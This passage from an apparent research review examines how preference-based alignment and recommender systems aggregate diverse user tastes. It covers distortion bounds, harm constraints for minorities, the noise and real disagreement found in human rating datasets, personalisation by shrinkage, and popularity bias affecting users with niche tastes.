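How often the assumption holds depends on how developers collect data. It is natural when annotators compare answers from the model about to be trained, but much less likely to hold for a dataset such as PRISM, which combines answers from several models.

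### A good average can hide a badly served group

All of these results concern the average over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example of what that average leaves out. Two groups of equal size have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two possible responses. Every shared policy, including one that mixes the responses, has an average utility of one half. Giving each group its preferred response yields an average of 1.

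Distortion doesn't measure this loss, because it compares a shared model only with other shared models. Every shared policy in the example has a ratio of exactly 1, which is a perfect result. The average is also the same whether a policy gives one group everything or gives each group half.

If one group is larger, the policy with the highest average leaves the smaller group with nothing. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge the general point, calling high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient". (Brodkey and colleagues also develop a method with separate guarantees for each group, which requires the model to know who belongs to which.)

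### Turning limits on harm into constraints

A shared model can still protect a minority if its developers accept lower average utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the highest average utility within chosen limits on harm. The method needs an estimate of what each person or group prefers, which anonymous comparisons alone cannot provide. It also assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its level of detail or whether it contains a warning.

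They describe a model by its impact vector, which gives, for each feature, how much more of it the model delivers than a coin flip between the available answers would, averaged over all requests. A person's benefit is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The impact space is the set of all vectors that models can achieve or come arbitrarily close to.

This description makes the problem much easier because people's benefits depend on the impact vector through simple sums, whereas they depend on the model's internal parameters in complicated ways. The impact space is also convex, which means that any mixture of two points in it is in it too. A rule such as "this group must do at least as well as under a coin flip" removes part of the space with a straight cut. Finding the best average in what remains is a linear programme, which standard software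 solves reliably.

Suppose half of all requests involve a choice between a detailed and a brief answer, and the other half a choice between an answer with a warning and one without. Always giving the detailed answer has an impact of 0.25 on detail, because it gives half a unit more detail than a coin flip would on half of the requests. Never giving the warning has an impact of −0.25 on warnings. All users have a weight of 1 for detail, but the weight for warnings is −1 for 80% of users and 3 for the other 20%.

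| | Best average | Best average with neither group below a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer, when offered | 100% | 100% |
| Warning, when offered | 0% | 33% |
| Benefit to the 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Benefit to the 20% | −0.50 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The limit lowers the average benefit by 11%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a limit is equivalent to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. In this example, the minority's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.27. At that weight, the gains and losses from warnings cancel out, so including a third of them is as good as including none. The extra weight is 0.067, and each unit of benefit that the limit secures for a member of the minority lowers the population average by the same amount.

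Developers can choose other limits, such as letting each person lose at most 5% of the most they could have gained, or making the worst-off person as well off as possible. But these limits can't remove the basic constraint of a shared model. In the example with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), a coin-flip limit for both groups forces an even mix, which gives each group half of its maximum utility.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to four sets of human choices: which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, whom to save in a trolley problem, and which of several LLM responses was better. They fitted a separate set of weights to each participant.

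Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from 2,387 annotators of LLM responses. When they assumed that annotators chose very consistently, both RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. Limits on harm removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the limits became stricter. Wojtowicz and colleagues report "some reduction in mean welfare" without giving a percentage. The reduction came from protecting a small number of people, which made everyone else worse off.

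That last finding is hard to interpret, because the few people whose participation most hurt others could have unusual needs or could just have badly estimated weights. The annotators made 57 comparisons each on average, and the fitted weights predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. The researchers also used two random halves of the data to estimate separately how much each person's participation affected each other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 for LLM responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. Limits for groups would probably be less vulnerable to estimation errors than limits for individuals, since the errors partly cancel within a group.

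The trade-off should also depend on the kind of disagreement. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed over how much each one mattered. A model that favours those features benefits nearly everyone, so a coin-flip limit should rarely have much effect. On trolley problems and LLM responses, people often wanted opposite things, so protecting one person is more likely to mean overruling another.

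### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A worst-case bound has to cover every population its assumptions allow, however unusual. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) notes that real preferences often have a structure that rules out the pathological examples behind such bounds, so it studies how to compute the best possible distortion for a given set of preferences.

In the Pell Grant example, the actual loss is smaller than the bound allows. With only two options, RLHF and Nash learning both choose the one that wins the pooled vote. At steepness 4.6, the grant information wins 51% of comparisons, so both methods choose it and lose nothing, although the bound allows a loss of a factor of 2.34. At steepness 10, both choose the other content and lose a factor of 2.5, half of what the bound allows.

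Real choices show a similar gap. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied random dictatorship, which answers each request as a randomly chosen person would want. Its worst-case distortion is infinite. On their data it lost a substantial but limited share of the best average benefit:

| Choices about | Loss compared with the best average | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points |
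| LLM responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

These losses are relevant to RLHF, although they are not the losses from limiting harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled, error-free choices has the same effects on average as random dictatorship, if each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question. The result applies to a model that gives each answer as often as the fitted formula predicts. Training with a weak drift penalty favours the majority more than such a model does, so its losses could be quite different.

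The Nash bound is also infinite when choices contain no errors. But when Brodkey and colleagues applied Nash learning to real coffee ratings, they measured a distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served group.

Distortion is a ratio, and its worst cases rely on outputs that are worth nothing, or almost nothing, to most people. If every available answer is worth at least 0.6 to everyone, no method can have a distortion above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. That assumption may be reasonable when correct answers differ only in wording and tone, but not when advice is useless or dangerous for some readers.

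A method with a better worst-case guarantee can also give a worse result for a particular population. In the 60–40 example with answers A, B and C, suppose that nobody makes errors, and that the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. RLHF chooses B, but Nash learning chooses A, despite its better worst case.

Brodkey and colleagues prove a more informative bound, which depends on how much people disagree. It uses the gap in average utility between the best shared policy and an ideal in which everyone gets their own favourite output. At steepness 4.6, Nash learning falls short of the best shared policy by at most 1.34 times this gap. If the ideal averages 0.85 and the best shared policy 0.80, Nash learning averages at least 0.73. That is 92% of the best shared policy's average, whereas the worst-case bound guarantees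 only 43%. If everyone has the same favourite and the drift limit lets the model produce it every time, the gap is zero and Nash learning matches the best shared policy.

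## What human ratings show about real disagreement and noise

Averaging ratings usefully cancels out noise. But the larger the share of raters' disagreement that comes from real differences in preference, the worse the average user represents real people.

To tell real disagreement from noise, researchers need more than one rating per person. They can ask the same person to rate the same thing twice, check whether people agree more within groups than between them, or try to predict someone's ratings from that person's earlier ones.

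### Asking the same person twice

For a choice between two outputs, repeated questions give a simple formula:

lasting share of disagreement = 1 − (how often people reverse their own choice) / (how often two different people disagree)

Suppose two randomly chosen people disagree on 48% of choices, and people who see the same pair again reverse their choice 12% of the time. Then three quarters of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in preference.

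The cleanest estimate of how much disagreement is real rather than noise comes from survey answers, not ratings of AI outputs. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. For 49 questions, the paper subtracted the average answer from each person's answer and measured how much of the remaining deviation persisted. Lasting differences made up 61% of the variance in these deviations, and noise made up 39%. A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 came from differences specific to one person and one question, such as liking jazz more than most people do.

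Gârbacea likewise attributes disagreement among annotators of AI outputs to genuine diversity rather than labelling noise, but there is less direct evidence for AI outputs, and it supports this view less strongly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers that used saved information about them with answers that didn't. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

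On a two-way choice, two random people disagree at most half the time on average. With a reversal rate of 32%, at most 36% of disagreement would therefore be lasting. This figure is rough because the 68% is based on 75 comparisons, which gives it a margin of error of at least 11 points, and because some people who appeared to reverse their choice may have called the answers about the same the second time.

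Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical text scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion but had to give a score. Another 32% were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

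Those percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and it is hard to tell how common those were. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. But the paper also reports an average gap of 24 points and a median inconsistency rate of 56% per annotator, which are hard to reconcile with the 20%. PRISM participants also often scored several answers side by side, so the same greeting might reasonably get a lower score next to a better answer.

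The evidence is clearer in the other dataset, PluriHarms, whose annotators scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When an annotator scored two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

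Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that this noise doesn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency.

People can also be steady in their judgements and still disagree. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how similar two responses were. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, they always came within one point of their first rating. They agreed with each other much less. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters seem to have had different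 and fairly stable ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, and similarity is not preference.

The amount of noise probably depends a lot on the question. When asked again, people give fairly consistent answers if they have a settled opinion or see a clear difference, and much less consistent ones if both options are acceptable. If so, an assistant that follows the average where people are inconsistent does them little harm.

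### From majority labels to models of individual raters

Much of this work began with classifiers that detect toxic comments. Developers typically asked several people to label each comment and kept only the majority label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warned that this limits the representation of minority perspectives. It cited an earlier finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. A few activists among many crowd workers would be outvoted nearly every time they disagreed, and the final labels would not show the disagreement.

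In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much disagreement these labels concealed. Their method estimates how often annotators contradict themselves and uses this to separate each person's stable opinion from noise. It then compares the classifier's predictions with those opinions instead of the majority label. On one toxicity task, the classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the method already allows for noise, most of the fall should reflect lasting disagreement, which no classifier with a single output per comment could remove.

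*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on individual annotators' labels to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a "jury", for example half women and half men. The system then draws matching annotators from the data and combines their predicted labels.

The model that used annotators' past labels predicted individual labels with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on pooled labels. If all disagreement had been noise, past labels could not have helped. But some of the gain may come from learning who is generally strict or lenient. Earlier work cited in the paper greatly improved individual predictions just by adding a fixed correction for each annotator.

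Modelling individuals also improved predictions of the average label, cutting the error from 0.41 to 0.27. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did, and this changed 14% of the classifications.

*NUTMEG* (2025) jointly estimates how competent each annotator is and where groups consistently give different labels. It can then discount spam while keeping a separate label for each group.

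### Datasets that keep the disagreement

These methods need data that records who gave each answer, and researchers have since released several large datasets that do this. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of live conversations to detailed profiles of the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which people choose between four answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) includes many ratings of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto.

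| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings of the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | One from every rater |
| PRISM | 68,371 answers from 21 models | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Usually one |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 in five countries | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Artificial Hivemind | 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers | 25 for each item | 25 |

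(A larger DICES set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings of each from people in India and the US.)

The conversations in DICES come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. Just over 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

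Safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts may have applied a stricter policy, or they may have noticed dangers that only a minority of the crowd saw, in which case the majority label would be a poor guide to safety however many people voted. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from rater error or poor task design.

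Adding raters doesn't separate real disagreement from error. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimated that preference ratings of audio need three or four raters per item for moderate reliability, and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rating. If "moderate" and "good" refer to the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, both figures imply that raters share only about a quarter of the variance in a single rating. The rest is a mixture of differences in taste and error, and averaging over more raters reduces both.

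Jiang and colleagues used their 25 ratings per item to test reward models and language-model judges. The models' scores matched average human ratings less well when people disagreed strongly about an item, and when answers were similar in quality. The researchers conclude that current methods assume a single notion of quality and miss "idiosyncratic" preferences.

Some of this drop is statistical. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality across all answers. If researchers keep only a set of answers with a quarter of the variance in quality, the correlation falls to about 0.35, even though the model's errors are no larger. Averages of 25 ratings are also less precise when the raters disagree. And because nobody rated an item twice for this test, the disagreement could be taste or noise. Where the drop is real, it shows that reward models are poor guides even to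 the average user on contested answers, which is a separate failure from using an average in the first place. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's claims about how similar different models' outputs are, but don't examine its human ratings.)

The disagreement that ratings can show also depends on which answers people see. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from a range of models and looked for two types of values that are common worldwide. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that favoured tradition and religion, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. When they asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If annotators never see the answer they want, the dataset will make them look more alike than they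 are. Community Alignment therefore uses answers written to have diverse values, although these may produce more disagreement than everyday use does.

### How much groups explain

Even a large difference in preferences between groups defined by a trait such as age or nationality has surprisingly little effect on how often individuals agree. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer answer A to answer B. Two people agree 52% of the time if they are from the same group and 48% of the time if they are from different groups. Group membership explains just 4% of the variance in choices. But the groups have opposite majorities, so a developer who had to pick one answer for each group would pick A for the first and B for the second.

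PRISM, a study by Kirk and colleagues, found that groups ranked models differently. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Individuals' ratings still differed when people asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists.

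Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone. Compared with a representative panel, a panel of white participants tended to pick models that served the whole population better but non-white people worse.

No model in PRISM suited most people. The US favourite was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. PRISM was not designed to measure how often people would change their minds, so it can't show whether the other 55% of choices reflected lasting preferences.

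The DICES results on race depend on the measure of agreement, so they are weak evidence about any group. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability measure, but White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues counted how many people chose the most popular answer.

Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that a language model can predict very little about individuals from their demographic traits. They had a model predict people's answers to 133 other survey questions. With only demographic information, its predictions explained 2.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average. With full records of their earlier surveys, it explained 4.4%. A statistical model that could also learn from other people's answers to the same questions reached 9%. This is far below the 61% that was stable in the repeated survey, so these descriptions would miss most of the lasting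 differences between people.

Politics seems to be an exception. In the repeated survey, the language model's predictions captured 13 percentage points of question-specific variance on ten policy questions, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions. A subgroup's average may therefore be useful for political topics but nearly useless for most others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) models preferences for AI systems as a baseline plus separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics. Such a model can find differences between groups, but not between people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

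Carelessness is unlikely to explain the group differences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent they were.

Zhang and colleagues also found differences within countries when they surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between a default answer from a Llama model, a balanced answer, and two answers that expressed opposite values. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. Every country had people with all four combinations of these values.

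Noise probably accounts for part of this spread. Each participant saw 20 prompts, perhaps seven for each dimension. People who picked randomly among the three prepared answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is enough to spread them across all four combinations. But noise of that size wouldn't hide two widely separated groups, and Zhang and colleagues found a single peak near the balanced position. On these values, the average user is therefore in the most crowded part of the distribution, rather than in an empty space between clusters as in Gârbacea's drawing.

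In English, all 21 models gave answers that fell away from that peak and leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, in a region that matched only 41% of people's scores. An assistant that followed the average would have been more balanced, so averaging did not cause this mismatch.

### When the average is the better guess

Even when people's differences are real, the average can be the best available guess about an individual. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answer better than a language model that had a description of that person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the assistant had instructions to use participants' personal information wherever possible, participants preferred the answer written without it 49% of the time and the personalised one 35%.

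The reason is that information about one person is usually scarce and noisy, while an average over thousands of people is precise. Suppose people's true tastes vary around a known population mean with variance τ², and each rating equals the person's true taste plus an independent error with variance σ². After n ratings, the expected squared errors are:

- τ² for the population mean
- σ²/n for the average of the person's own ratings
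- τ²σ² / (nτ² + σ²) for the best blend of the two

If a person has given n ratings, σ² is the variance of the noise in those ratings, and τ² is the variance in true preferences between people, then the mean of the person's own ratings is a better estimate of their true preference than the population mean only when n is greater than σ²/τ². The most accurate estimate is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of n / (n + σ²/τ²) on the person's own mean and the rest on the population mean.

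If tastes have a variance of 0.5 and each rating has an error variance of 4, the break-even point is 8 ratings.

| Ratings from the person | Error of own average | Error of population mean | Error of best blend | Weight on own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |

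The blend has a lower expected error than either guess alone, however many ratings the person has given, so a designer who knows the two variances doesn't have to choose between the average and the individual. With one rating, the blend stays close to the population mean, and it moves towards the person's own ratings as more are collected.

The break-even point can be much lower or higher. In the survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the noise was only 0.63 times as large as the lasting differences, so a single earlier answer to the same question would be a better guide to someone's stable view than the average. Answers to other questions help much less. If all they share is a person's general tendency to answer high or low, it takes about 15 of them to estimate that tendency better than by assuming it is average. Even a perfect estimate would remove only 6 of the 61 points of lasting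 variance. Personalised reward models therefore depend on finding tastes that go together, so that a person's rating of one answer helps predict their rating of another.

A subgroup's average can replace the population mean in the formula. If membership explains 4% of the lasting variance, the error of the average falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. If the population consists of two uniform camps and the system knows each person's camp, the error falls to zero and individual ratings add nothing.

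All these errors are averages over people, so they hide differences between typical and unusual users. For someone whose taste is two standard deviations from the mean (1.41 in the example), the population mean has a squared error of 2, so their own ratings become the better guess after more than 2 ratings, rather than more than 8. At 8 ratings, the blend has an expected error of 0.63 for this person, slightly worse than the 0.50 from their own ratings alone. For someone with exactly average taste, the blend's error is 0.13. A system with few ratings can't reliably tell these two people apart, so the rule that is best on average pulls its estimate of the unusual person's taste too far towards the average.

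## What recommender logs show about users with uncommon tastes

A recommender often has more than a hundred past choices from each user, so it should be able to tell an unusual taste from noise more easily than a rating study can. Researchers replay logs, the records platforms keep of what people watched, read, rated or visited, to check whether recommenders make this distinction.

### How a replay works

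To test a recommender, a researcher hides part of each user's history, such as the latest item or a random fifth, and trains the recommender on the rest. The researcher then checks which hidden items appear in the list it produces for each user. Precision is the share of the list made up of hidden items, and recall is the share of hidden items that appear in the list. Another common score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for hidden items near the top of the list.

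Most studies then average the score over all users, which can hide large losses. Suppose 90% of users score 0.40 and 10% score 0.10, for a mean of 0.37. A new version moves the majority to 0.42 and the minority to 0.05. The mean rises to 0.383, so the new version looks better, although the minority's score has halved.

A recommender can achieve a respectable average score without personalisation. *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) compared four personalised methods with recommending the most popular films to everybody, using MovieLens 1M, a standard test set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. Recommending the most popular films had a precision of 0.182. Two personalised methods did worse (0.107 and 0.122), and the other two did only somewhat better (0.214 and 0.223).

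### Popularity lift and miscalibration

Other measures compare a user's list with that user's whole history. Popularity lift is the usual one for popularity bias:

popularity lift = (average popularity of the list − average popularity of the history) / average popularity of the history

An item's popularity is the number of users who have chosen it. If the films in a user's history have 200 viewers on average and the recommended ones have 500, the lift is 1.5, meaning the recommended films are on average 150% more popular.

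The formula uses averages, so it can miss a bad match. Suppose half of a user's films have 1,000 viewers each and half have 10. A list of films with 505 viewers each has a lift of zero, yet it contains neither the hits nor the obscure films that the user watches. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole spread of popularity. For each of several percentages τ, it finds the popularity level that τ of the recommended items fall at or below, then the share τ̂ of the user's history at or below that level. The popularity calibration error is the average of (τ − τ̂)², which is zero for a perfect match. In the example, the level is always 505 viewers and τ̂ is always 50%, so the error is 0.05 when τ is set to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

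Miscalibration applies the same idea to categories such as genres. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, written at Netflix, measures it with the KL divergence:

miscalibration = sum over genres of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. A genre missing from the list would cause a division by zero, so Steck replaces q with 0.99q + 0.01p.

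Steck's example is a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If a recommender has no other information, always guessing romance is right 70% of the time, while guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% is right only 58% of the time. More information about individual films doesn't necessarily lead it to recommend action. Steck estimated from MovieLens data that the tenth most likely film in a genre is a little under half as likely to be watched as the first. But this user chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, so the tenth romance film is still about 11% more likely to be watched than the first action film, and the most accurate list of ten contains only romance.

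Even when a recommender's estimates of this user's preferences are exact, it can recommend only films that match the larger one, because it scores each film separately and fills the list with the ones the user is most likely to choose. Other users' tastes don't cause this failure.

### Calibrated re-ranking

Steck's remedy leaves the trained model alone and reorders its output. It looks for the list that maximises

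(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' predicted scores) − λ × miscalibration

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration counts. The procedure starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the film that raises the total most.

Steck's user loses little. The table assumes that each film is about 8% less likely than the one above it in its genre, which fits Steck's estimate.

| Action films in a list of ten | Miscalibration | Expected hits lost |
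|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 5.2% |

Adding the first action film to an all-romance list removes most of the miscalibration and loses less than 1% of the hits. Even that loss may not matter to the user. Someone who wants romance on 70% of evenings and action on 30% finds nothing suitable in an all-romance list on three evenings in ten, and one good action film gives them something to watch on those evenings.

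Calibration takes a person's history as the target, which is sometimes a mistake. Lin et al. (2024) imagine a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then moved to historical novels and finally to science fiction. If she read at a steady pace for those ten years, a list that matched her full history would be 70% thrillers. Giving recent choices more weight helps with this. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, add that calibration can reduce variety for someone whose history covers a single genre. Steck suggests mixing some unfamiliar genres into the target, so that the list isn't limited to what the user already watches. (In a live test, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, found that users stayed as engaged when re-ranking matched their taste for popular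 items.)

### Do niche users get the worst recommendations?

Early studies suggested that they do. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, counted the most popular fifth of films in MovieLens 1M as popular. They then divided the users by how much of their history was popular:

- Niche users were the lowest 20%. More than half of their films were unpopular ones.
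- Blockbuster-focused users were the highest 20%, with over 85% popular films on average.
- Diverse users were everyone else.

For all three groups, every personalised method recommended films that were more popular on average than those in the users' histories, and the popularity lift was always highest for niche users. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), a later paper from the same team, describes niche users as getting "a steady diet of popular movies".

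Part of that pattern comes from the formula, which divides by the average popularity of the films in the user's history. Suppose everyone's list consists of films that 30% of users have seen. A niche user whose past films were seen by 10% of users on average has a lift of 2, and a blockbuster fan whose average is 25% has a lift of 0.2. The niche user gets a worse match, but the gap between list and history is four times as large (20 percentage points compared with 5), while the lift is ten times as large.

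A shortage of data doesn't explain the mismatch. Niche users in MovieLens had rated more films than other users, perhaps because keen viewers run out of popular films to rate. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) found the same pattern and noted that longer histories should improve recommendations.

One possible explanation is that models of limited size favour common tastes. Suppose 90 users like only films 1 to 10, and 10 users like only films 11 to 20. A model that can store only one pattern of taste minimises its squared error by learning the majority's, and it then predicts that nobody likes films 11 to 20. It gets 95% of its 2,000 predictions right but misses every film the minority likes. A model that could store two patterns would make no errors. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) proves a general version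 of this result, in which a recommender that has explored too little recommends popular items to a minority who would prefer niche ones.

Users can sometimes repair the problem themselves. If enough majority users interact with a niche item, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the model to keep. In a simulation using Goodreads data, 80% of the mainstream readers added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But this required most mainstream readers to take part and to misreport their own tastes.

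Two studies from 2025 also find that niche users get worse recommendations. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested four kinds of recommender on MovieLens 1M and on Yelp reviews of businesses in Arizona. Niche users had the lowest NDCG with every model on both datasets. With one neural model, they scored about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while diverse users scored up to 0.7. Niche users also had the highest popularity lift in most settings, in some cases above 2.5. Two of the four models represented each user with only five or eight numbers, which may have been too few to capture minority tastes.

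Miscalibration followed the pattern less consistently. It was always worst for niche users on MovieLens, but on Yelp two of the models were worst calibrated for blockbuster fans.

Parsarad and Wagner mainly studied differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can infer one person's data from the system. Strong noise during training often made popularity lift negative because it made the model worse at distinguishing popular items from unpopular ones. Random recommendations also have a low lift, so a low lift doesn't show that a model has overcome popularity bias unless accuracy is measured too.

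The other study, *Reading Between the Lines* (Kalra and Daniil, 2025), sorted 5,229 books from the Book-Crossing website into 25 themes and generated ten recommendations for each of 5,424 readers.

| Readers | Themes in their history | Themes in their recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Moderates | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Generalists | 10.2 | 7.2 |

Kalra and Daniil conclude that the algorithms push both specialists and generalists towards about seven themes. The evidence is weak for generalists, because ten books can't cover 10.2 themes. Even ten books drawn at random from ten equally favoured themes would cover only about 6.5 on average.

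The result for specialists is harder to dismiss, because the recommendations replaced their main themes with generally popular ones, such as vampire fiction and American classics. Specialists who read mostly unpopular books were among the worst affected. Some readers may have looked specialised only because their histories were short, since someone who has rated five books can show at most five themes.

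Popular books made up less than 30% of what long-tail readers read, but these readers didn't necessarily have unusual interests. Many read less popular books on common themes. Calibrating recommendations to the mix of themes they read would do little for them, because the lists could match their themes and still contain the wrong books.

### Cases where niche users do well

Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, define niche users more broadly, as the half of users whose items are less popular on average. They report recall for LightGCN, a neural recommender, with its standard training:

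| Dataset | Recall for all users | Recall for niche users |
|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (visits to places) | 0.181 | 0.201 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Amazon (reviews of books) | 0.035 | 0.032 |

These figures imply that recall for the mainstream half of Gowalla users was about 0.160, so niche users got better recommendations than mainstream users did. Only the Amazon data fit the usual account, in which niche users get worse recommendations.

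Schirmer and colleagues found that recommenders can also favour obscure items too much. They trained SASRec, which predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, on four datasets. Its recommendations covered too narrow a range of popularity. On average, they matched users' taste for popular items well in one dataset and were slightly too obscure in the other three. Because these are averages, some niche users may still have received lists that were too popular, but developers can't assume that every recommender should be adjusted to suggest more obscure items.

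A low score for a group also doesn't prove an aggregation failure, because some tastes may be hard to predict with any method.

### Giving some users and items more weight

Who counts as the average user depends on how training weights the data. If each logged interaction has equal weight, someone with 500 interactions counts fifty times as much as someone with 10, while equal weight per user makes them count the same. Liu and colleagues' method, PAIR, gives each user a weight of (number of interactions)^α and each item a weight of (popularity)^−β. Setting α to 0 treats users equally, setting it to 1 treats interactions equally, and a larger β gives more weight to unpopular items. They choose the α and β that give the highest recall for all users on a separate part of the data.

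Many niche users were very active. Users who were above the median in activity and below it in their taste for popular items made up 23% to 26% of users but 38% to 45% of interactions. Adding their data to the training set improved overall recall more than adding data from the same number of users in any other group. Part of the benefit probably comes from quantity, since active users each contribute more data, but adding data from active mainstream users helped less.

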